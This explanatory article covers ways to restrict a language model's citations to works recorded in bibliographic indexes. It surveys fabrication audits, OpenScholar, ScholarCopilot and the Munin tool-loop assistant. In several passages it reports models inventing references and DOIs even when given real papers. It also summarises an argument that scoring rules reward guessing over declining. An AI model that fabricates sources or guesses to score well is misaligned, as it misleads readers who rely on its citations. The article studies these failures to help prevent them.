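# Restricting a language model's citations to records in a bibliographic index

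## Why models invent references, and what citing only from an index guarantees

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and when people ask it for scholarly references, some of those it gives are to works that don't exist. One remedy is to let the system cite only works recorded in a bibliographic index, a database of published works such as OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar or PubMed. There are three main designs. The system can search the index first and let the model cite only from the results. It can let the model send queries to a scholarly search service as it works. Or it can block, at every step of writing, any text that does not continue a title or identifier in the index. All three aim at an existence guarantee, which means that every citation the system can output corresponds to a record in its index. The guarantee does not cover whether the work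 supports the sentence that cites it.

### How a model writes a reference from memory

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, a rare surname several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a string of n tokens is the product of these steps:

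P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

When a language model writes a reference from its training alone, it does not look anything up in a list of published works. Its training text contains many references in only a few layouts, so the layouts are easier to learn than the facts in each reference. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which it lists as a 2023 article in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Each part of the citation plausibly follows the one before it, but the researchers could find no such work in any major database.

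Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, checked 17,443 references from four older models against Crossref and Semantic Scholar. In no condition could they confirm more than 47.5% of a model's references. When they told the models to cite only works from a given span of years, nearly every reference had a year in that span, but the share they could confirm for Claude Sonnet fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) for 108,000 references in eight citation styles. The style made no measurable difference to accuracy. With fifteen references to a prompt, no model got the author list right more than 13.3% of the time.

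There is a statistical reason to expect this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, and got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. Their explanation starts from the observation that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They prove that

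err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model outputs a plausible falsehood, and err_iiv is the same model's error rate when it classifies strings as valid or not, on a test where half are valid and half are random falsehoods. V is the set of valid strings and E is the set of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model cannot distinguish true from false statements about some kind of fact, it will write falsehoods of that kind.

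The result implies a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The details of a little-cited paper seem similar, since nobody could work out its third author or page numbers from its title. Later training could in principle teach the model to decline. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer.

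Measurements fit the idea that models invent references when the relevant papers are rare in their training data. Xu and colleagues could not match 27.61% of the references that models dated to 2000, and 98.75% of those dated to 2025. Part of that rise comes from the training cutoff, because a model cannot have memorised a paper published after it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) put the same questions to ten models. Different models often cite the same well-known papers but rarely invent the same one, and titles that only one model produced matched an indexed work 16.5% of the time, against 95.6% for titles that three or more models produced.

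### Records, identifiers and three kinds of error

A record is one entry in a bibliographic index. It holds a work's title, authors, year and venue, and an identifier, which is a string unique to that record. The most common identifier is the DOI, which a web service turns into the work's address; PubMed assigns its own numbers. An identifier specifies which work a reference means, but a reader cannot tell whether it is correct just by looking at it. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

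*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, supports the claim that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" reward a model for guessing. A *fabricated citation* for this claim might read "Brown and Wilson (2024), *The Price of Silence in Neural Text Evaluation*", which sounds plausible but does not exist. A *corrupted reference* would credit *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to "Kalai, Brown and Wilson (2023)". A reader can still find the paper by its title, but two of the authors and the year are wrong. An *unsupportive citation* would be the paper by Chen and colleagues, with every detail correct. A hurried reader might accept it because it is about false references, but its subject is which details models get wrong, and it has no experiment on how tests award points.

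A fabricated reference can be hard to distinguish from a corrupted one. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. It had the right authors and venue, but the real title is far longer, so automatic searches failed and a person had to find the paper. Studies also count different errors as "hallucinations". *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) includes both non-existent papers and real papers with wrong details. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what rule the study used to match references to real papers.

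Two separate measures track whether citations support their claims. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim, and *citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Suppose a paragraph makes five claims and has six citations. If four of the citations support the claims they follow, precision is 4/6. If three of the claims are fully supported, recall is 3/5. A system can raise precision by citing less, but this can lower recall.

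### How often references from memory turn out false

In the newest audit, Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it without web search. They ran the models in April and July 2026. Software looked for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and a person reviewed every candidate match. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that was in none of the four. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. The test may be harder than ordinary use, because the researchers already knew that 50 of the 69 removed references were fabricated, so some passages may have had no obvious paper to name. The audit doesn't cover models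 released after May 2026.

In Naser's figures, also from 2026, the share of references that fail a database check depends heavily on the matching rule. Ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, produced 69,557 references. Software compared each with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. With a pass mark of 80, the failure rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a pass mark of 65, it ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%. The references that scored between the two marks are mostly real papers; a web search confirmed 71 of a sample of 75. Much of the failure rate at the higher mark is therefore due to corrupted references or poor matching rather than invention.

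The overall failure rate may also make the models look more reliable than they are. It is 41.7% across all 69,557 references, but 74.1% when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for foundational work. Because the overall rate is lower than both, it presumably includes Naser's other prompts, which gave the model a list of papers to choose from. The 3,030 control responses contained no citations, but the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so they are weak evidence for Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when asked for them.

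Xu and colleagues tested thirteen models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, across 40 areas of computer science. They extracted 331,809 references and counted one as valid if its title was at least 0.9 similar, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a title in the DBLP index, Google Scholar or the open web. The share of references that failed ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. A manual check confirmed 392 of 400 failures. The published rates combine runs with and without online search, so they don't measure recall from memory alone. Search made no consistent difference to the failure rate.

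Some invented references are published. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints, and compared the share of untraceable titles with the share before ChatGPT. From the excess, they estimate that four collections contained 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025, a projection from data that end in August. That is between 0.21% and 1.91% of references, depending on the collection. These figures don't measure how often models invent references, because they include only what was left after authors had chosen and sometimes checked their references.

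### Finding the right record

A system that cites from an index must first search it for relevant records. *Keyword search* ranks records by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It works well for exact names but can miss synonyms, so a search for "heart attack" may not find a paper that only uses "myocardial infarction". *Embedding search* uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks records by how close their embeddings are to the query's. This catches the synonym, but it can also return a paper on a neighbouring topic instead of the one the user named. Many systems run both searches and merge the results.

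The usual measure of success is *recall@k*, the share of correct works that appear among the first k results. If R is the set of correct works and T_k the first k results, recall@k = |R ∩ T_k| / |R|. If three of four correct works are in the top ten, recall@10 is 0.75. A model that can cite only from those ten results cannot cite the fourth work.

### What the existence guarantee covers

Let I be the set of records in the index, and C(s) the set of works that the system cites for a claim s. The existence guarantee holds if, for every output the system can possibly produce and every claim s in it,

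C(s) ⊆ I

A guarantee must cover every output the system can possibly produce, and instructions to the model do not achieve this. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test that gave a model four real papers and asked for a survey of six subtopics, two of which none of the papers covered. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations, 27 of them by attaching invented authors or dates to real identifiers. With a software gate in place, two models fabricated none out of 168. However, this result comes from a sample and is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 7% for each model. A guarantee has to follow from how the software works. Access to search does not provide one either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models that could search the web still produced false references.

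The formula C(s) ⊆ I requires every cited work to be in the index, but it does not require any cited work to support s. In *MagTrace* (2026), a study of the literature on magnetic materials, 21 of 122 real papers that a model cited from memory had abstracts that contradicted the claim they were cited for. A system that cites nothing also satisfies the formula, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The system may therefore always leave a claim uncited when no record fits. This is called *abstention*, and it is sometimes the right choice.

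The guarantee also depends on the index's *coverage*, the share of works worth citing that the index contains, because the model cannot cite a real work that has no record. A record also does not prove that a work exists. Xu and colleagues describe a paper on hardware Trojans that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. The journal's archive does not contain it, and the volume and page numbers do not fit. If an index builds records from reference lists, a reference invented earlier can become a permitted citation. Even when C(s) ⊆ I, the model can still garble the printed details if it writes them itself.

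The alternative to citing only from an index is to let the model write freely and check its references afterwards, but checkers miss some bad references and flag some good ones. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) tested a checker on 467 bad references and 2,889 good ones. With GPT-5.6 Luna as its underlying model, the checker missed 89 of the bad references and flagged 54 of the good ones. The machine-learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions with an automatic checker and, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), reported a significant rate of false alarms. Finding a bad reference also doesn't always reveal the right source. Of 423 bad references that Tong and colleagues studied, only 252 led back to a single real work. However, a checker with access to the open web can accept a real work that the index lacks. *PaperClaw* (2026), a system for automated research, combines the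 two approaches by running its checks before drafting and giving the writing model only the entries that pass.

The three designs restrict the model at different points, and each leaves a different opening for a reference from memory.

| Design | Where it restricts the model | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Search first (retrieve-then-cite) | Before writing: software chooses the records that the model sees | A reference from memory, unless software rejects everything outside the results |
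| Tool calls (structured requests that the model writes and software executes) | During the work: each query returns records from the search service | A reference that no query returned, unless software compares citations with the results |
| Constrained decoding (tokens that would break a rule get probability zero) | At each token of a citation | A work that the model names in ordinary prose, where the blocking is switched off |

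## Searching the index first and citing from the results

A retrieve-then-cite system first finds passages that look relevant to the user's question, then gives them to the model as a numbered list and prompts it to cite them by number in its answer. A well-documented example is OpenScholar, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built to answer questions about scientific literature. The preprint *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, and Ai2 announced in February 2026 that the journal *Nature* had accepted the paper (*Now in Nature*, 2026). The preprint's measurements use models from 2024, so they are better evidence about the design than about what current models can do.

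Asai and colleagues summarise the design in one line:

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question, D is the collection of papers, and R is the search. The language model G uses the question and the search results to produce an answer y with citations C. The existence guarantee holds if every citation comes from the results and every result comes from the index.

### From the question to a numbered list

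The first step turns the user's question into search queries. OpenScholar uses the question unchanged for two of its three searches. For the third, a language model reduces it to keywords, because Semantic Scholar's search service handles long questions poorly. Keywords can lose the meaning of a question. One example question in the preprint asks how to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles, but a search for "nanoparticles" and "cooling" might return papers on coolants that contain nanoparticles.

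The first search can return as many as a thousand passages. To prepare for it, Asai and colleagues split 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks, added the paper's title to each block, and computed an embedding for each of the resulting 234 million passages. When a question arrives, software computes its embedding and retrieves the 100 nearest passages. It adds the ten most-cited papers that Semantic Scholar returns for each keyword and ten results from a web search of academic sites.

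A relevant paper can drop out here if its embedding is not close to the question's or if it is too new to have many citations. It can also drop out if it is behind a paywall, because OpenScholar then has at most its abstract. The mix of sources also slightly weakens the guarantee that a cited work exists, since a work becomes citable if any one of the three searches returns it, and a web result is not necessarily a record in a bibliographic index.

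Reranking takes the question and the pool, and returns the few passages that the model will be given. In the preprint's tests, it returned five passages for questions about a single paper and ten for questions that needed several. The first search is fast but crude because it computes the embeddings of the question and the passage separately. The reranker is a second model that processes the question and one passage together and scores the passage's relevance, which is more accurate but far too slow for 234 million passages. To create its training data, Asai and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, score passages from 1 to 5. Passages scored 4 or 5 became good examples and those scored 1 or 2 became bad ones, so the reranker's standard of relevance comes from another model's ratings. The software also keeps at most three passages per paper and takes citation counts into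 account, so a little-known paper with exactly the right result may be left out.

The losses from searching and reranking add up. If ten papers are worth citing, the first search finds eight of them, and the reranker keeps five of those, recall is 0.5. Even a perfect writing model cannot raise it without another search.

Software then numbers the remaining passages and puts them in the model's prompt with the question. The same work can appear in the list twice, for instance as a preprint and as a journal article. *Medea*, an AI agent for discovering therapies, collects papers from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and removes duplicates by comparing exact titles and DOIs. This would miss a preprint published under a new title and a new DOI. A longer list can also make the output worse. When Asai and colleagues gave more than ten passages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, its answers became less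 correct and its citations less accurate. A version with extra training for this task handled twenty.

### Drafting, revising and listing the references

The model drafts an answer from the numbered passages, putting a number after each claim that needs a source. An expert's answer to the nanoparticle question shows the intended form. The expert writes that feedback cooling is the most common method and cites "Millikelvin cooling of an optically trapped microsphere in vacuum", then cites another paper for a second method, which uses an optical cavity. The first citation probably doesn't support its claim, because a report of one cooling experiment is unlikely to establish which method is the most common. A model can make the same mistake, attach the wrong number, or state something from memory and cite a passage on roughly the same subject.

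To revise its draft, the model writes up to three sentences of feedback, for example that the answer covers only one type of task and needs results from others. If something is missing, the model also writes a new query, and software runs the search again and adds the passages it finds. The model then rewrites the answer once for each piece of feedback. Revision is the only step that can make up for a poor first search, but only if the feedback identifies what is missing. Rewriting can also make an answer worse. When Asai and colleagues used this process to produce training data, a language model rated the first draft above the final one about 20% of the time, because the later versions were over-edited or repetitive.

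After the revisions, the model is told to check that the retrieved passages support every claim that needs a source, and it inserts a citation for any claim that lacks a proper one. The preprint describes no rule for deleting a claim that none of the passages support. A model that must find a citation for a sentence it wrote from memory may choose the closest passage even if that passage does not support the sentence, when it would be better to abstain.

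The last step turns the numbers in the text into the reference list. Software can look up each number and copy the details from the record. If the software rejects any number that matches no candidate, the list will contain only works that the search found.

### Scores with and without retrieval

To test OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. For 100 computer-science questions, experts listed the points that a good answer should contain. For another 108 questions, experts wrote full answers with citations, taking an average of 56 minutes per answer. The other 2,759 questions have no reference answers, so they test only the citations. The benchmark also includes three older datasets of questions that a single paper can answer.

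On the 100 computer-science questions, a language model awards 60% of the correctness score for the experts' points and 40% for general qualities, including length and the presence of citations. A different model checks the citations sentence by sentence. It produces a score called F1, which combines citation precision P and citation recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A paragraph with a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 3/5 has an F1 of 0.63, or 63 on the 100-point scale that Asai and colleagues use. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system cannot get a high score by citing only one claim well.

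The table shows their results for the computer-science questions, with correctness first and citation F1 second. In the middle column, the model gets passages from the first search. The last column adds the reranker, the feedback and the citation check.

| Model | From memory | With retrieved passages | Full OpenScholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (with extra training in the last column) | 41.9 / 0.0 | 46.7 / 26.1 | 51.1 / 47.9 |
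| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 / 0.0 | 48.5 / 24.5 | 52.5 / 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 / 0.1 | 52.4 / 31.1 | 57.7 / 39.5 |

Retrieved passages alone raised GPT-4o's correctness by 7.4 points, and the rest of the pipeline added 5.3. Some of the 7.4-point gain may come from the scoring rule, which gives marks for citations and quoted excerpts. Citation F1 rose much more, from almost zero to 31.1 with retrieved passages and 39.5 with the full pipeline. Even so, no system in this comparison reached a citation F1 of 50 on these questions. PaperQA2, an earlier system for answering questions from papers, scored 48.0 for citations and 45.6 for correctness. It also had a higher citation F1 than the 8B version of OpenScholar on two of the other three sets of questions that need several papers. OpenScholar's clearer advantages are correctness and cost. An answer from the 8B version cost about $0.003, compared with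 at least $0.30 for PaperQA2.

Asai and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Without the reranker, citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for the 8B version and from 39.5 to 22.9 for the GPT-4o version. No other component mattered as much, which suggests that citations support their claims mainly when the model is given the right passages. Removing the feedback step raised the 8B version's citation F1 to 50.2 but lowered the GPT-4o version's to 31.0. Removing the citation check lowered the 8B version's to 44.0 and the GPT-4o version's to 30.6.

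The abstract of the preprint describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as "on par with human experts", which matches the scores, but the experts' scores are low. On the 108 questions with full answers, the experts' citations had a precision of 44.4 and a recall of 41.5, against 42.5 and 43.2 for the 8B version of OpenScholar. The GPT-4o version scored lower, at 38.0 and 37.1. Either experts often cite papers that don't support their sentences, or the measure is too strict. Asai and colleagues give a reason to suspect the measure, which treats each sentence separately and so counts a sentence as unsupported even if the citation in the next sentence covers it. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many citations are wrong.

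Sixteen experts compared the systems' answers with the human ones. They preferred the system's answer 70.0% of the time for the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar, 50.8% for the 8B version, and 31.9% for GPT-4o without retrieval. Length might explain some of this, since OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones. But when Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the length of a human one, the experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases. These preferences are weak evidence about citation quality, since the experts gave citations as a reason for their choice in only 9% of 59 sampled explanations. Some experts also complained that the cited papers were outdated or less relevant than better-known work.

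### The share of cited papers that do not exist

Asai and colleagues also counted how many of the cited papers exist. Without retrieval, GPT-4o listed 5.74 papers per computer-science answer on average, and 4.52 of these (78.7%) did not exist. In biomedicine, the share was 94.8%. For the two Llama models, the share ranged from 78.1% to 97.6%. The 8B version of OpenScholar cited 9.65 papers per answer in computer science and 6.25 in biomedicine, and all of them existed.

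The abstract gives GPT-4o's range as 78–90%, which does not match the 94.8% in the detailed results. The figure describes a May 2024 version of GPT-4o working from memory, so it is not a good estimate for current models or for models with search. A 2026 guide from UW-Madison Data Science, *OpenScholar*, still uses it to illustrate how general-purpose models behave. The audit by Topaz and colleagues includes models from 2026 and is a better guide to what to expect today, although its task is too different for a direct comparison.

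The models without retrieval scored near zero on citation F1 partly because they invented papers. Another cause was that most of the real papers they cited did not support the claims, as Asai and colleagues found by looking up the abstracts. Retrieval eliminated non-existent papers from the test answers and gave the model text on which to base its claims. A system that replaced each invented title with a similar real one would eliminate the non-existent papers but would not give the model that text.

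### Searching while the model writes

OpenScholar searches mainly for the user's question, but a long article also needs sources that can't be predicted from its topic alone. An introduction might mention GPT-4 in its third paragraph and need a reference there. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ScholarCopilot, which searches each time the text needs a citation. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 500,000 computer-science papers from the preprint server arXiv, using the references they could match to a database.

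In ScholarCopilot, the model outputs a special retrieval token where a citation belongs. The model computes a list of numbers for this token that reflects the text so far, and the system uses the list as the query's embedding. Software compares it with the stored embeddings of 670,000 papers and inserts abstracts or key excerpts from the nearest ones into the model's context before the model continues writing. The user can also request a citation or change the suggested paper.

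The training has to teach the model both to write and to produce useful query embeddings. It does this by minimising the sum of two losses, which are numbers that measure how badly the model does at each task. The first is the usual loss for predicting text:

L_g = −Σ_t log P(x_t | x_<t, c)

Here x_t is the next token in the training paper, x_<t is everything before it, and c is the text of any papers that the search has inserted. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the words that the authors really wrote. The second is for retrieval:

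L_r = −log [ exp(sim(q, d⁺)) / (exp(sim(q, d⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, d⁻))) ]

In this formula, q is the embedding at the retrieval token, d⁺ is the embedding of the paper cited there, and each d⁻ is the embedding of a paper not cited there. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the right paper has a similarity of 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1, L_r is 0.74. If training raises the right paper's similarity to 0.9, L_r falls to 0.69. Some of the wrong papers come from the same article's reference list and are usually on related subjects, so the model has to learn which paper fits the sentence as well as which ones fit the article.

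The total loss is L_g + λL_r, and Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives the two tasks equal weight.

ScholarCopilot's developers tested its search on 1,000 papers that they had left out of training. They hid each citation and everything after it, then checked whether the system could find the cited paper. ScholarCopilot ranked it first in 40.1% of cases, compared with 15.0% for E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose embedding model, and 9.8% for BM25, a standard keyword search. The cited paper was among ScholarCopilot's top ten results in 64.8% of cases (recall@10), more than twice the embedding model's rate.

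The comparison favours ScholarCopilot in some respects. It had trained on half a million papers of the same kind, and it could use the whole text before the citation, while the two baselines searched with only the last sentence. Wang and colleagues chose the short queries because longer ones made the baselines worse. Their results show that training a search model for this task helps, but not how much of the gain comes from the retrieval token itself, since an ordinary search model with the same training might also have improved.

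For a citation system, the remaining errors matter more than the lead over the baselines. In 59.9% of cases, the first result was not the paper the authors had cited, and in 35.2%, that paper was not among the first ten. All of these suggestions are real papers, so the system can still guarantee that every source it cites exists. Some may also be good choices, because a sentence often has several suitable sources and the test counts only the original one as correct. But a user who accepts every first suggestion will probably get many citations that do not fit.

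Wang and colleagues also tested a version that searches and cites but is never given the text of the papers it cites. GPT-4o compared both versions' writing with the original papers and scored it out of 25. The version given the text scored 16.21, and the other scored 15.53. Most of the difference was in coherence (3.66 against 3.25 out of 5) and academic rigour (2.87 against 2.58). The version with the text described specific details and made fewer mistakes about the cited work, while the other tended to write general statements that would fit many papers. The scores measure the quality of the writing, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the citations support their claims. They do suggest that a system should use a paper's text while writing the sentence that cites it, rather than adding the citation afterwards.

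A search-based system can still cite badly, as a sample from a baseline for ScholarCopilot shows. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-72B, a model about ten times larger than ScholarCopilot, the results of a search with E5-Mistral and asked for an introduction to a paper on image generation. It cited the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models, for ways of scheduling noise in an image generator. It also cited a 1998 paper for a score based on CLIP, a model from 2021. Both papers are real and famous. ScholarCopilot's collection covers only 2007 to 2024, so if the baseline searched the same collection, the 1998 paper must have come from the model's memory. ScholarCopilot's sample had more relevant citations, though it cited one paper twice at the same point in a sentence.

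### Telling a model to cite only the results, and making anything else impossible

Instructing a model to cite only the numbered passages doesn't guarantee that it will. In the *Paper Pilot* test, gpt-5.2 invented citations even though it had real papers to cite.

Placing retrieved documents in a prompt does not strictly limit a model to citing them, although *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* says that retrieval "constrains model outputs to the retrieved documents". OpenScholar's drafting step and citation check, for example, are both instructions to a model. Its perfect result for citing papers that exist is probably due in large part to the numbering, because a number can lead only to a passage in the list. But the model can also name a work in the sentence itself. It may remember the work from training or copy the name from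 a retrieved passage, since the passages come from the body text of papers, which cite other papers. A sentence could begin "Brown and Wilson showed" and end with the number of a real but different paper.

To prevent a model from citing works outside the candidate list, software has to control what counts as a citation. It can let the model write only a number from the list at each citation, and either block other numbers or reject them afterwards. ScholarCopilot goes further by having the model produce an embedding at the retrieval token instead of a number or name. The stored record nearest to that embedding always belongs to the collection. This protects only citations made through the token, so software has to separately catch any reference the model types as ordinary text.

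The following table compares the two approaches for a list of ten passages.

| What happens | With an instruction only | With software that enforces the list |
|---|---|---|
| The model cites number 14 | A citation that leads nowhere may reach the reader | Software blocks or rejects it |
| The model names a remembered paper in a sentence | The name reaches the reader | The same, unless software also checks the prose |
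| The model cites passage 3, which does not support the claim | The citation reaches the reader | The same |
| No passage fits the claim | The model may cite from memory, cite a poor match or abstain | The model can only cite a poor match or abstain |

In the last case, enforcement can replace a fabricated citation with a real one that doesn't support the claim. Whether this happens depends on how easily the system can leave a claim uncited. OpenScholar's final check encourages adding a citation, and ScholarCopilot's search always has a nearest paper, however far away it is. A minimum similarity score could let such a system return nothing, but it would also reject some good papers whose embeddings are far from the query.

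## Letting the model call scholarly search services

When none of the retrieved passages supports a claim, a retrieve-then-cite system can only cite a poor match or nothing. A model with a search tool can also try a different query. It writes the query as a tool call, and software sends it to the search service, adds the response to the model's context, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

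### One search in OpenAlex

Suppose a user asks how much of the scholarly literature is free to read, and wants a source. The developer has given the model a description of a tool called `search_works`, and the model writes this request:

```
{"tool": "search_works", "query": "prevalence of open access articles", "limit": 3}
```

The developer chooses the tool's name and arguments. Software then translates the request into the form that OpenAlex's *API reference* specifies:

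```
GET /works?search=prevalence of open access articles&per_page=3
```

OpenAlex looks for these words in each work's title, abstract and full text. According to OpenAlex's *Search* page, it ignores words such as "the", treats "possums" and "possum" as the same word, and requires every remaining word to match. It ranks the results mainly by how well the text fits the query, and citations can raise a paper's score by at most half. Shortened to one record and a few fields, a response might look like this:

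```
{
  "meta": {"page": 1, "per_page": 3, "cost_usd": 0.001},
  "results": [
    {
      "id": "W2741809807",
      "doi": "10.7717/peerj.4375",
      "title": "The state of OA: a large-scale analysis of the prevalence
                and impact of Open Access articles",
      "publication_year": 2018
    }
  ]
}
```

The title shows that the paper is on the right subject but doesn't give a percentage, so the model should read the abstract or full text before citing the paper for one. It can request the record by its DOI with `/works/doi:10.7717/peerj.4375`. If a 2018 paper is too old for the question, it can search again with `filter=publication_year:>2022` added. It then writes the answer and cites the identifier from the record, which software can use to fill in the details of the printed citation.

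Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the sets of records that the n calls return. The existence guarantee holds if, for every claim s,

C(s) ⊆ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ ⊆ I

The first part requires software that stores all returned identifiers and rejects any citation that is not among them. The second part can fail if one of the tools searches the web, as one of OpenScholar's three searches does.

### What changes when the model chooses the queries

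In a fixed pipeline, software always runs the search. In a tool-call loop, the model decides which tools to call and in what order, according to a guide for researchers from SMU Libraries. The model can therefore use earlier results to decide what to search for next. For example, it can look up a survey mentioned in an abstract, or add a word to a query that returned papers on the wrong disease. But it can also stop after one poor search, or answer without searching.

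In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) compared the two designs on 199 questions about biology papers. Munin is an open-source assistant that searches a research group's own collection and, if the group allows it, scholarly services and the web. The collection contained every paper needed to answer the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | From memory | With five fixed results | Tool loop, own collection only | Tool loop, with outside services |
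|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.7 | 12.6 | 70.4 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.7 | 21.1 | 66.3 | 87.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.7 | 10.1 | 48.2 | 56.3 |

When the models could call outside search services, they made about seven to nine tool calls per question. They did worse when given five fixed search results than when given none. The two Qwen models often declined to answer when the results lacked the information, and gpt-oss-20b stopped without answering 162 of the 199 questions.

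The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of letting the model choose its queries. The fixed results were five abstracts, whereas the model could read whole papers in the loop, and many of these questions ask for details that an abstract might leave out. A fixed pipeline that supplied passages from the full text, as OpenScholar does, might have done much better. The loop also produced answers that were better supported by the retrieved text. A small checking model found support for 54.0% of the claims in Qwen3.8's answers, compared with 28.2% for the fixed results. Both figures are probably too low, because the checker compares each claim with one passage at a time and misses claims that need two passages to support them.

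### Where the loop can go wrong

A model may search for a paper that does not exist. One example is "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", an invented reference that Xu and colleagues found in a NeurIPS paper. If the model searches for the exact title in quotation marks, OpenAlex should find nothing. Without quotation marks, OpenAlex looks for works that contain all of the words anywhere, so it may return real papers on software watermarking. The model could then drop the reference, cite one of the real papers, or attach a real paper's identifier to the invented title.

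Tools that require an identifier create a similar problem. Fischer and colleagues point out that a model that needs a DOI to open a paper, but doesn't have the right one, makes up a plausible one. If the invented DOI leads nowhere, the tool returns an error. If it belongs to another paper, the model may read that paper and quote it accurately, with no sign that it is the wrong one. The citation passes the test above because the tool did return the record. Munin therefore also accepts titles, and it flags any DOI that appears neither in the user's question nor in an earlier result.

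Fischer and colleagues tested this with 100 requests about papers that do not exist, 80 identified by an invented DOI and 20 by a description. Qwen3.8 correctly declined all 100, Qwen3.6 declined 98, and gpt-oss-20b declined at least 72. Another 20 of gpt-oss-20b's responses were blank. None of the three models cited a paper from the local collection in response, but this count includes only DOIs that belong to papers in the collection, so it would miss an invented DOI or an irrelevant paper from elsewhere.

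An empty list of results is also easy to misread. The paper may not exist, or the query may have had too many words, since OpenAlex requires all of them to match. The record may also lie outside the part of the index that the tool searches. By default, OpenAlex searches a core of more than 300 million works and leaves out a further set that would add about 60%. A tool that handles errors badly can also return an empty list after a technical failure, such as when OpenAlex rejects a request for being longer than about 4,000 characters.

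Search services also limit how much a user can search. OpenAlex has a daily budget, which a free key raises tenfold, and Anthropic's *Using the PubMed Connector in Claude* tells users to wait and try again if they get a rate-limit message. A model that does not wait may complete the answer with references from memory. Software that allows citations only to returned records prevents this. If every call fails, the set of returned records, R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ, is empty, so the model cannot cite anything.

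A tool can help the model respond correctly by reporting why it found nothing. Munin's reading tool distinguishes between a paper it read without finding the answer, a file it could not read, a title that matches several papers, and a paper it could not obtain. Only the first is evidence that the paper does not contain the answer.

Fischer and colleagues also tested what happens when the right paper is missing, by turning off outside access and removing the source papers for 50 questions from the collection. Qwen3.8 had answered 27 of these questions correctly with the papers present. Without them, it declined to answer 24 of the 27, got two right and got one wrong. The loop can therefore lead to abstention when a search fails, but this was a small test of one system, which its developers had designed to allow abstention.

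Munin allows the model at most 30 tool calls per answer, then has it write up what it has found. Its developers put this limit in the software because prompting had twice failed to prevent excessive searching.

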